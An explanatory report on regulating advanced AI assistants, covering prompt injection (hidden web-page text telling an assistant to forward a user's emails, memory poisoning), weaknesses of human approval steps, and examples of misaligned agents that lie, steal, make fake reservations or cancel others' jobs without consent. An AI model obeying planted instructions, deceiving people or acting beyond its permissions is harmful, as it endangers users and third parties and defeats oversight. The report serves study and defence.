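# Whether and how to limit advanced AI assistants

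## What AI assistants do and what can be limited

An AI assistant is software that takes instructions in ordinary language and plans and carries out actions for the user. Early versions, such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, have existed for more than a decade and mostly handle one command at a time. The newer kind, which researchers call advanced AI assistants, can read a person's email, compare flights, fill in a form and pay, often without anyone choosing each step. As of late 2026, several companies offer them to the public. Lawmakers, courts and the companies are working out whether binding rules should restrict how firms build these systems and how people use them, and if so, what the rules should restrict.

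*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines an assistant as an artificial agent that people talk to in ordinary language and whose function is to "plan and execute sequences of actions" for a user, in one or more fields, in line with what that user expects. "Function" refers to what the designers intend the system to do, so an assistant that sends the wrong email is malfunctioning but is still an assistant. A law that defined assistants by what they succeed in doing would not cover them when they failed.

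The word "expects" matters too, because users expect things they don't think to say. Someone who asks for a cheap hotel wouldn't think to add "and don't cancel my other bookings to pay for it". Gabriel and colleagues want an assistant to avoid surprising its user and to check in before it does something the user may not foresee. Within those bounds the assistant has autonomy, meaning that it works out how to reach the goal the user sets, and decides and does some things without a person choosing or approving each step.

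Asked about hotels in Lisbon, a question-answering chatbot lists some, while an assistant books one. Searching the web doesn't make a chatbot an assistant, since many chatbots do it. According to *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, an agent uses what it finds in a repeated cycle of planning and acting until it has finished a task of many steps. Terminology is unsettled, and the regulators call this kind of system an "agent" and use "assistant" for a weaker one that leaves the last step to the user. Products that act this way for individuals, through those people's email, shopping and bank accounts, are personal agents.

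### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types: find me four days in Lisbon in March for under £900, and book it.

The sentence goes first to a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Without further training, it only continues text. Developers train it further on examples of good conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, then connect it to ordinary software that carries data in and out. For the Lisbon request, the model produces a plan to settle the dates, find flights, find a hotel and pay. Some systems split the work between several agents. The DRCF gives the example of a supervising agent that waits until the accommodation agents have succeeded before it hands anything to the flight agents, so that the user doesn't end up with a flight but nowhere to stay.

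An assistant with memory can use details the user did not type, which may include past trips or a complaint about a 6 a.m. departure. Storing more of these details reduces how much the assistant has to ask, but it also puts a more complete record of the user's life in one place.

The assistant uses tools to carry out its plan. It either sends a request through an API, a channel that a program provides for requests from other programs, or works a website as a person would, by clicking and typing. In both cases, the model produces text describing the action it has selected, and the surrounding software performs that action and returns the result as text. The model then uses the result to produce the next step.

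The assistant can't do much of this until the user gives it access to a calendar, a mailbox and perhaps an airline account. On a help page for its earlier product, ChatGPT agent, OpenAI warns that signing the agent in to websites lets it see emails, files and account settings, share the files and change the settings. The assistant needs only a confirmation email or two for the trip, but access to a mailbox generally means access to everything in it, including emails from people who have never heard of the assistant.

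The last step is payment. Gabriel and colleagues mention a model that reaches a banking app and starts a transfer. At this point a developer can cap the assistant's spending or add an approval step, which makes the assistant wait until a person agrees to the next action. The DRCF warns that without such a limit, an agent may compare offers, accept the terms and pay almost at once, and the user may struggle to follow what happened. If the fare was non-refundable, the user may then be unable to get the money back.

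### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in a web page, email or file that an assistant reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. In the earlier hotel example, someone could hide an instruction on the web page, in white letters on a white background, for any AI system that reads it to forward the user's recent emails to a certain address. A human visitor wouldn't see the instruction, but the assistant would read it along with the room rates and might follow it.

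The weakness comes from how language models work. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, a model does not separate data from instructions because "there is only ever 'next token'" (a token is a word or part of one). The user's request and the hotel's text reach the model in a single stream. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, is a similar problem, but programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately. Nobody has found an equivalent solution for language models, and the NCSC thinks it quite possible that nobody will.

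The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* treats prompt injection as a danger that developers can reduce but not remove, and tells them to assume that an attacker has direct access to any tool the model can use. A chatbot without tools can be tricked into giving a bad answer, but an assistant with access to a mailbox and a bank card can also be tricked into using them. Rules that narrow these permissions therefore reduce the harm, even if the model is just as easy to trick. They also make the assistant less useful. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the NCSC's author pointed to one proposed fix that its inventor admitted would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

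*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. This finding doesn't establish how often such attacks work. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes work by the security firm Forcepoint on a slower version of the attack, in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page in its memory as a "fact" and relies on it weeks later during an unrelated task. Requiring the user's approval before payment might not catch this, since the purchase would look reasonable and the user wouldn't know where the reason for it came from.

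Developers also can't just keep adding approval steps, because too many make the important ones less effective. In an explanation of how it protects agents from malicious links, OpenAI notes that frequent warnings and false alarms can train people to click through prompts without thinking.

### What is on sale: OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, on September 29, 2026. On December 2, it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and brought them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, according to Forlini's Fortune article *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts its user connects, and it can start a task without being asked. Dots compete with Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of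 a Dot that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and begins a refund request once the user approves. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and remembers past conversations and decisions. OpenAI built Dots to ask before sensitive actions such as changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software, and users can add their own rules, according to Forlini's launch report, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (2026).

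In March 2026 the DRCF described a system that starts and coordinates multi-step work without constant prompting, and needs human approval only for high-impact decisions, as "still mostly theoretical". Six months later OpenAI was selling something very close to it, called Dots agents. But according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, the company delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns less than a day before the launch, and the first Dots ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra.

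### What a limit can apply to

A rule can take hold at almost any point in the Lisbon booking, or long before it, when a company decides what to build.

| Target of the limit | What the rule does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Building a system | Forbids anyone to create systems above some level of capability or of some design, such as agents that choose actions for their effect on a goal over a long period | Proposed bans on the most capable systems |
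| Autonomy | Requires approval steps, or forbids systems that can act without any | The proposal to forbid fully autonomous agents |
| Access to accounts and data | Narrows permissions, caps spending or restricts what memory may keep | A spending limit on a personal agent |
| Access to other firms' services | Lets a website turn assistants away, or obliges it to admit them | Amazon's attempt to shut out Perplexity's shopping agent |
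| Human-like behaviour | Restricts how a system may act as a friend, partner or confidant | China's and California's rules for companion chatbots |
| Tasks reserved for licensed people | Keeps work such as therapy or prescribing for professionals, or admits AI on conditions | Illinois's ban on AI therapy; Utah's prescribing pilot |
| Release | Delays a finished system or restricts who can have it | OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra |

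Several of these limits can address the same harm, but their drawbacks differ greatly. For example, a ban on building capable assistants would prevent the attack that used a hidden line on the hotel page, but it would also prevent assistants from making legitimate bookings. Requiring approval before any email is sent would stop the theft if the user read the request carefully. Giving the assistant access only to travel confirmations would leave the attacker little to steal, without requiring the user to check anything. Delaying the release would allow time for testing, but according to the NCSC, testing won't remove the weakness.

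Limits can also change over time. Under staged permission, a system may do more, with less supervision, as evidence about its performance builds up. This suits tasks where people can count the errors. It is harder to apply where harm is rare or slow to appear, because a clean record is then weak evidence of safety.

### Who sets the limit and who must obey it

A limit is binding if someone other than the restricted party can enforce it, through a law, a court order or a licence. It is voluntary if a company sets it for itself and can lift it alone. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra was voluntary. The confirmation before a Dot changes a password is also voluntary if no law requires it, because OpenAI could drop it in the next update.

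The line between the two is a little blurred, because a company that advertises a safeguard makes a claim about its product. The DRCF lists protection against false or misleading claims among the consumer rights that providers of agents must respect. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has a section headed "You're always in control". In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, the campaign group Privacy International had examined that promise in OpenAI's earlier claims, and warned that such firms, and the data their tools collect, may become targets for exploitation. Consumer law can hold a company to its description of a safeguard, but it generally leaves the company free to change the safeguard and the description together.

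The other distinction is between rules on makers and rules on users. Rules on makers apply to a small number of firms before anything goes wrong, and those firms can change the product for everybody at once. These rules face what the DRCF calls the "many hands problem", in which one company may supply the model, a second the assistant and a third the service that deploys it, and each can blame the others. Rules on users can catch deliberate misuse that no maker intended, but the authorities have to find the users, and an honest user may not know what the assistant did. Both kinds of rule are harder to enforce for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the maker cannot recall copies and may never learn who has them.

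There are several reasons to make limits binding, even though companies have their own reasons to avoid disasters. Some of the people at risk are not customers, such as correspondents whose confidential emails an assistant might pass on by mistake. Customers themselves cannot judge a risk that comes from invisible text, or from an undisclosed partnership that steers the assistant towards one airline. Some harms, such as a leaked document or a permanent deletion, cannot be undone. Competition also discourages caution, because every approval step makes an assistant less convenient. A firm that keeps these steps may lose customers to one that removes them, even if both would rather keep them. These reasons support binding rules in general but do not show that new ones are necessary. The four UK regulators hold that agents already fall under existing law on data protection, finance, communications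 and consumer rights.

Each limit has to be judged separately, but the same questions apply to all of them. Does it bind the maker, the user, or a third party such as a shop? What harm does it prevent, and is there evidence of that harm or only a plausible story? What do people lose? The DRCF expects agents to help people compare prices, switch suppliers and cancel contracts, and sees particular value for disabled people and those with limited English, for whom an assistant can read a page aloud or translate it. A rule that makes assistants overly cautious takes away some of these benefits. Can anyone enforce the limit? ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs every request it sends to a website, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, so a site can recognise and refuse it, but an assistant that someone runs at home on downloaded software doesn't have to sign its requests.

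## Google DeepMind's 2024 argument that assistants need limits

In April 2024, when personal agents such as Dots were still plans, Google DeepMind published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. Its first author, Iason Gabriel, is a political theorist on the company's staff, and most of his 56 co-authors also worked for Google. They wanted to settle what such products should and shouldn't do before companies sold them widely. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* argues that even assistants that work properly need limits, because an assistant can do exactly what its user wants and still wrong somebody else.

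### The argument

Gabriel and colleagues never set the argument out in numbered steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. An assistant acts in the world with little supervision, so what it does for its user also affects people who never agreed to deal with it.
2. Those people have rights and interests of their own, and the company that built the assistant has commercial aims. All of these can conflict with what the user wants.
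3. An assistant that follows only its user's wishes will therefore sometimes wrong other people, and one that follows only its developer's aims will sometimes wrong the user.
4. The market won't correct this by itself, because companies can profit from products that people like and find hard to leave, even when those products serve users badly over the years or harm people who don't use them.
5. So someone must limit what assistants do, and the user must not be able to lift all of those limits.

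The conclusion leaves open who "someone" is. If it is the developer, the limits depend on the same firm whose incentives made them necessary.

Much of the earlier work on AI alignment, which means getting a system to act on the right goals or values, focused on how one system could serve one person or group. Gabriel and colleagues instead describe a relationship among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes people who never use an assistant. They want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal", helping the user but holding back where that would wrong others.

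Gabriel and colleagues call an assistant misaligned when it disproportionately favours one party over another, or when it harms people without helping anyone. This definition covers eight kinds of misalignment. The examples below are theirs, though they don't always attach them to these headings. The example of fake reservations comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, a co-author whom Hendrix interviewed for *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants* (2024), and the example of the crashed booking system comes from the announcement they published with the report.

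| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own goal | The user | A scheduling assistant has learned to book meetings in restaurants. During a pandemic it lies about how well a vaccine works so that its user keeps going, and the user falls ill. |
| The assistant's own goal | Society | A coding assistant has learned to seek clicks on an "accept" button. It steals billions of dollars to bribe people to click. |
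| The user | Society | A user asks for a quiet restaurant. The assistant makes 50 fake reservations to keep the other tables empty. |
| The developer | The user | A company advertises a fitness assistant as working for the user's health, but has also tuned it to hold the user's attention. |
| The developer | Society | A firm's software buys up tickets in bulk for resale, and ordinary buyers pay more. |
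| Society | The user | A state-run assistant coaxes private information out of its user for surveillance, in the name of national security. |
| Nobody | The user | A New Zealand supermarket's AI meal planner recommends a drink that would produce chlorine gas. |
| Nobody | Society | Thousands of assistants try to book the same service at once and crash the booking system. |

The meal planner and the ticket software are real cases, and most of the others are imagined. Gabriel and colleagues deliberately omit two possible entries. They see it as a business problem, not a moral one, if strong privacy protections favour the user over the developer by cutting the company off from valuable data. They also think it doesn't matter morally if a user frustrates the assistant's own goals, since they assume the assistant has no moral standing.

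The limit depends heavily on what "disproportionately" means. Every restaurant booking takes a table from someone else, and an assistant that never put its user first would be useless. Hardly anyone would defend the 50 fake reservations. A harder case is an assistant that checks for cancelled hospital appointments every second, and so gets its user seen ahead of people who can only phone. Gabriel and colleagues think intuition will settle many cases. For the rest, they look to principles that a society has agreed on through a fair process, which raises the question of who runs it.

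### The limits they name

Some proposals limit who may use an assistant and for what. Age restrictions, backed by identity checks, would control children's access, and a default "safe mode" would stop the assistant from discussing certain high-risk topics. Others limit how an assistant talks. Developers could have it use phrases such as "I think" and "I feel" less often, give it a voice that doesn't sound human, and restrict output that flatters, bullies or gaslights people (makes them doubt their own experience). None of these is an outright ban. Gabriel and colleagues say researchers still need to find out what makes users feel pressured. They also suggest limiting memory and personalisation, which can make software feel like a trusted friend, but concede that an assistant with less memory is less useful.

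AI assistants flatter users partly because developers train them by rewarding answers that people like, and people like agreement. Gabriel calls the result "social reward hacking", according to TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, a summary of a Guardian profile. Partly because of his work, Google now trains its models not to pretend to be people.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* calls on lawmakers to address only a few problems, including deceptive impersonation. Governments could require companies to disclose when an assistant is in use, or ban people from using one to impersonate a human online. In 2018, California passed a law against using bots to mislead people about the bots' artificial identity in a sale or an election. Critics say the law lacks the enforcement needed to make anyone comply.

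According to Perrigo's 2024 profile of Gabriel in TIME, the report recommends a more general scheme in which companies sort an agent's actions into those it may take automatically, those that need a person's confirmation and those it must never take. On the trip to Lisbon, comparing fares could be automatic and paying could need confirmation. Falsely telling the airline that the user has a disability, to get a better seat, would be prohibited.

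Even when confirmation works well, it protects only the user. It doesn't protect the airline or the other passengers, because the user may gladly approve an action that harms them. Someone who badly wants a quiet anniversary dinner might also approve the 50 fake reservations. If society has claims that the user can't waive, actions that violate them have to be prohibited.

### From "must" to "may consider"

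In the announcement, Gabriel and colleagues wrote that "limits must be set on this technology". The report's recommendations are much softer, and most of the specific limits on an assistant's behaviour are suggestions to the firms that make it. Developers "may consider limiting" first-person language. Age restrictions and safe mode are examples under the advice to "consider what safeguards would best provide robust protection for vulnerable users". The advice on flattery and gaslighting is to "consider plausible ways" of restricting them. Policymakers "should consider legislative tools" against political misuse and deceptive impersonation.

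The argument is no firmer on whether an assistant must identify itself. Google DeepMind's April 2024 report described an assistant that emails possible collaborators from its user's account. It left open, as a "product question", whether the assistant must say what it is or whether "minimal forms of impersonation" are acceptable. In July, Gabriel, one of the report's authors, told Hendrix that AI agents "should always self-disclose".

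In a chapter on cooperation, Gabriel and colleagues come closest to asking for binding limits on assistants in general. They write that some constraints would have to come from a regulator or an agreement among developers, with penalties high enough that no company gains by letting its assistants break the rules. A regulator might also need the power to make a company withdraw an assistant already in use, much as aircraft manufacturers have to recall a faulty product. Their reason is that some harms will show up only after release, since no laboratory can reproduce what happens when a whole society uses assistants.

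The DeepMind researchers may have gone no further than advice to "consider" a limit because the products they were writing about barely existed. They were also writing from inside a company that planned to sell those products. Perrigo recalls that Google's founders warned in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users, and that Google now makes most of its money from advertising. TNW reports that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has described the AI race as "wartime". A company under that kind of pressure can easily drop advice that only asks it to "consider" a limit.

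### When every assistant serves its own user

Gabriel and colleagues also predict that even if every assistant serves its user faithfully, all the users may end up worse off. Economists call this a collective action problem.

Suppose ten people ask ten assistants for a hotel room in Lisbon on the same weekend. Each assistant can book one room, or it can hold three refundable rooms and cancel two at the last minute. If every assistant books one room, each traveller's trip is worth £30 more to them than they pay for it. Holding spare rooms gives a traveller flexibility worth £10, but each assistant that does it pushes up prices, which costs all ten travellers £2 each.

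| What the other nine assistants do | Benefit to a traveller whose assistant books one room | Benefit to a traveller whose assistant holds three |
|---|---|---|
| All book one room | £30 | £38 |
| All hold three rooms | £12 | £20 |

Whatever the others do, holding spare rooms leaves an assistant's own user £8 better off. So all ten assistants do it, and every traveller ends up with £20 instead of £30, even though no assistant has malfunctioned. Requiring each user's approval wouldn't help, because each would have good reason to give it. A rule that binds all ten would help, such as a hotel policy of one room per guest. A single assistant that booked for the whole group would also help, because it would weigh the £10 gained from each set of spare rooms against the full £20 cost.

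People face the same temptation without assistants, but holding and cancelling rooms takes effort and is a little embarrassing. Gabriel and colleagues worry that assistants will pursue their users' interests without the social norms and concern for reputation that usually restrain people. Speed makes the problem worse. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped to wipe a trillion dollars off US share values in 15 minutes, and the fall stopped only when a "circuit breaker" paused the market. Most of the value came back within about 20 minutes. Gabriel and colleagues want similar safeguards for networks of assistants. Vallor told Hendrix that it may be acceptable for society to learn by trial and error where the stakes are low, but not with hospitals or the power grid.

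*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studies populations of agents that repeatedly and separately decide whether to try to use a shared resource, without knowing its capacity or how many others want it. Whether more sophisticated agents helped or harmed the group depended on how scarce the resource was, measured as the ratio of capacity to agents. When it was plentiful, overload fell almost to zero. If that holds for personal agents, the cases to worry about are ones like hospital appointments and festival weekends, which a regulator could often identify beforehand.

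### Testing the prediction

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran an experiment close to the hotel example. They wrote 77 scenarios in which several users compete for something limited. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. A third version kept the separate agents but didn't let them exchange messages. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement, with up to five leading models. The figures below are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

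| What the users share | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget too small for all their jobs | Value of finished work, against the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Machines for testing software before a release deadline | Value of work released, against the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar, with medical details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

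Without messages, the agents sharing the computing budget managed only 7%. But across the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other, because they still shared patient notes.

The remaining scenarios are the closest to products like Dots. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people asked their assistants to arrange a shared food order, a restaurant or a trip, and one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the separate assistants did. In 94–99% of the completed team runs, someone sent the request to the assistant that placed the order, but it reached that assistant's working context in time in only 47–67%. Assistants also undid each other's work. Depending on the model, 65–77% of team runs included at least one change that went against the request. In more than half of the runs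 with Claude models, an assistant made an unfounded claim about a person. Claude Opus 5 produced that count, partly by judging its own runs, and the researchers didn't check its verdicts against human ones.

These results support the prediction that groups do worse, but they give less support to the reason illustrated by the hotel example, in which each assistant gains at the others' expense. In the computing experiment, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, which looks more like passivity than hoarding. However, the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a limit that protected each user's jobs might have lowered the group's total.

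Paliskara and colleagues also compared agents only with other agents. They didn't test people making their own arrangements, the comparison a lawmaker would most want. Strangers who book rooms in the same city don't normally share an assistant, so the coordinator is a useful benchmark but rarely a real alternative.

The remedies may be more useful in practice. In the group bookings, the researchers reran Claude's failed attempts with software that blocked checkout until the assistant had read its messages. With this block, 73% of the Opus 5 reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without it. Putting one assistant in charge of checkout made almost no difference, but in the computing experiment, adding a lead agent improved results for teams of every size. At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's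 84.3%. Because each setting needed its own remedy, a general law on how assistants must cooperate would be hard to write at present. A duty on the shop or booking site that hosts the shared order, rather than on the assistant's maker, looks more promising.

### Limits on what adults choose for themselves

Gabriel and colleagues discuss John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that people may do as they wish unless they harm others, as a way to set limits on assistants. An adult who knows her assistant is software may still want it to flatter her and talk as though it has feelings, and the principle seems to allow that. It therefore challenges limits on flattery, human-like language and risky topics, but not bans on fake reservations or deceiving third parties, since those bans protect other people.

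One reply is that her consent is less valid than it looks. Valid consent requires the capacity to decide, the relevant information and freedom from control by others. A user who accepts the terms on the first day can't know how months of conversation will change what she wants, and once she is attached she may find it hard to leave. Mill himself thought a bystander could stop a man from stepping onto a bridge he didn't know was unsafe, because the man doesn't want to fall in the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this soft paternalism, which overrides a choice only when the choice isn't really voluntary. Soft paternalism justifies protecting children and limiting gaslighting, which undermines a person's judgement. It provides a much weaker case against flattery that a well-informed adult has asked for.

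Vallor told Hendrix that people sometimes need things from relationships that they don't want, such as criticism and conflict, which help them grow. A companion that keeps someone content may also draw them away from their friends and community, who then lose something too. This is an argument from harm to others, but it would also apply to many solitary hobbies, which few people would want the law to restrict. The evidence of harm was also thin. In the same interview, Gabriel said that early findings on users of Replika, a companion app, didn't necessarily show harm, even though one study found that 90% of them saw their companions as essentially human-like. China and California have since made rules for companion chatbots.

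"How do you know what is good for a person?" Gabriel asked in Axios' *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges*. Google DeepMind's report sets out three philosophical theories of well-being, which disagree about whether an assistant's flattery is good for a user. If well-being is pleasure, the flattery may be good for her. If it means getting what she would want after careful thought, the answer depends on whether she would then want to be flattered. If it consists of certain valuable things, such as knowledge and deep relationships, flattery could harm her even while she enjoys it, but someone has to decide which things count. The report doesn't choose among these theories, though a law against flattering adults would more or less have to rely on one.

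Such limits would also deprive users of some of the benefits that Gabriel and colleagues list. They hope that assistants will offer emotional support and coaching, and help people with private problems that they struggle to raise with anyone. A safe mode strict enough to block every high-risk topic would block some of that help. They note elsewhere that when a user is in distress, ending the conversation may be more dangerous than continuing it.

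All this favours defaults over bans for adults. An adult can switch off a safe mode or dismiss a reminder to take a break, so decisions about their life stay with them. Age checks still have a place, because a child can't give the same consent.

### Who may choose the values

Gabriel and colleagues expect the question "Who gave you the right to decide?" to keep coming back. It is hard for a company to answer, because developers often choose in private the principles on which they train their models. The people who rate a model's answers may be quite unlike the people who will use it, and averaging their ratings favours the majority's taste. A democratic state has a better claim, but only over its own citizens, and an assistant sold around the world could spread one country's values to all the others. States also have aims, such as surveillance, that can conflict with the user's interests.

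"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" argues that an assistant's values should come from a fair process. Representative groups of citizens could deliberate and agree on principles that people with different outlooks can accept. Researchers have tried this on a small scale. But a company that runs its own consultation also picks the questions and can ignore the answers. Vallor made a similar point to Hendrix, arguing that people need actual decision-making power as well as a part in the conversation.

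A better answer is that a team at the company is already choosing the values. It has decided how much the assistant remembers, whether it says "I feel" and which shop it checks first. Without outside limits those decisions stand, so the objection about standing applies to the company at least as much as to a legislature. For limits that protect people who aren't customers, a parliament that voters can remove has a better claim than a firm that answers mainly to its shareholders. According to TNW, Helen King, who sets DeepMind's strategy for responsible AI, has compared the work to making knives, because the maker can't control how people use the blade but can cover it and warn them. The comparison understates the company's power. Unlike a knife maker, a company that runs an assistant on its own servers can change the product after selling it, for every user in one update.

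The objection still has some force, especially against limits that depend on a particular view of how to live. People with very different values can agree that a restaurant shouldn't receive 50 fake bookings, and that someone who answers the phone should know whether the caller is a machine. They agree far less about how affectionate a machine may be. A binding rule on affection would need good evidence of harm, because shared values might not be enough to justify it.

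## The proposal to forbid fully autonomous agents

Gabriel and colleagues expected assistants to act on their own and asked what should limit them. Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models, proposed limiting autonomy itself. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the risks to people increase as they give up more control to an agent, and that nobody should build an agent with complete control.

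They do not object to agents that leave some control to a person. They sort systems into five levels, adapted from a Hugging Face blog post that introduced a library for building agents. The last column of the table below applies each level to the trip to Lisbon.

| Level | Who controls what | On the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | A person controls everything the program does. | The model tidies the wording of a list of hotels. |
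| Router | A person decides how each function works, and the model decides when to use it. | The model sends the request to the flight search or the hotel search. |
| Tool call | A person decides what the functions are, and the model decides how to run them. | The model runs the hotel search with dates and a price it has chosen. |
| Multi-step agent | A person decides which functions exist, and the model decides which to use, when and how. | The model searches, compares, books and pays, using tools the developer supplied. |
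| Fully autonomous agent | The system controls everything. | The model has no tool for a ferry company's website, so it writes a program that can book there and runs it. |

Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". They oppose building such agents mostly for security reasons. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers decide what code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own programs can create a way to contact them that no developer thought of, and might override the controls meant to stop it.

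The position paper doesn't say who would enforce the prohibition. It recommends that the industry adopt clear levels of agent autonomy, that developers and policymakers build reliable ways for people to override agents, and that researchers find methods to verify that an agent stays within its limits. To make the prohibition binding, a legislature would have to rewrite the definition of a fully autonomous agent so that a court could apply it.

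### A review sorted by values

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about what agents are, what they can do and what harm they might cause. They drew these from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They then identified 14 recurring values, including accuracy and truthfulness, and considered how the benefits and risks for each would change as agents became more autonomous.

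Mitchell and colleagues found three patterns across levels of autonomy. Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level, since a language model that invents facts will do so whether it is summarising text or shopping. Some values can bring either benefits or risks. An agent can save its user time if it is accurate, but someone has to find and fix its mistakes if it isn't. For privacy, safety and security, risk increases with autonomy. An agent that is able to spend from a bank account could empty it. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that this danger had kept technology companies from releasing agents that buy things by themselves, but OpenAI's Dots can now make purchases.

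A review like this is useful for identifying ways things can go wrong, including ones that a product page leaves out. It can't show how often these problems occur or how much damage they do, because it includes no count of incidents or comparison of agents at different levels of autonomy. The researchers rated each value using their own judgement, and much of the material records what people hoped or feared around the end of 2024.

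If risk rises with autonomy, that is a reason to prefer less autonomy everywhere, but it doesn't show that the limit should fall between the fourth level and the fifth. Mitchell and colleagues base that limit on the security argument and on their conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit", although their appendix lists "complete automation of complex processes" as a benefit.

### How small errors add up

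One of their concerns, that errors cascade through a long task, is easy to put into numbers. As an illustration, suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and that success at one step doesn't affect the next. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So an agent that seems very reliable at any one step makes at least one mistake in almost two-thirds of its 100-step tasks.

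| Accuracy at each step | No error in 10 steps | No error in 100 steps | No error in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. If the agent misreads the travel dates at the start, every later step may be wrong. It may also notice the mistake and fix it. An agent that was right 99% of the time at each step and immediately fixed half its errors would in effect be right 99.5% of the time, and would complete 100 steps without an uncorrected error in 61% of cases. Many errors don't matter, such as opening the wrong page and going back.

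The arithmetic supports a limit on how many steps an agent takes before someone checks its work, but not the particular limit that Mitchell and colleagues chose. The same arithmetic applies equally to a multi-step agent that only uses tools its developer supplied.

### What an approval step is worth

As a second illustration, suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a person has to approve each one. A reviewer who misses 10% of the harmful actions lets one through, while a reviewer who misses 90% lets nine through. Either way, the reviewer also has to deal with 990 harmless requests. At five seconds each, the 1,000 requests take almost an hour and a half.

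The argument depends on *m*, but researchers have measured slightly different things in trying to estimate it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers working with an agent, distinguishes how carefully people think they checked, what they visibly did to check, and whether they dealt with a planted defect.

Most self-reports about how carefully people check agents' permission requests come from programmers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (people could pick more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated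 the point of using an agent. Another had stopped to question a request to delete the computer's C drive, which suggests that the approval step has some use.

Records of behaviour look worse. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. But when Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of them. People may have more opinions about plans than about commands, but the rejection rate suggests that they pay attention when the decision seems worth making.

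Two experiments tested whether people catch the bad requests. In one, run for Anthropic, a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

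Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people more like the customers for personal agents. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action spent about eight seconds on each decision and let through 40% of this overreach. Thirty of them allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was a minor overreach, but 12 allowed the assistant to read private messages and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

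The table applies these rates to the illustration with 10 harmful actions. It counts Yan's overreach as harm, which overstates the danger of some of it.

| Who checks | Share missed | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 10 |
| People in Yan's study who approved each action | 40% | 4 |
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 86% | 8.6 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more requests | 95% | 9.5 |
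| Anthropic's automated check, on the same commands | 11% | 1.1 |

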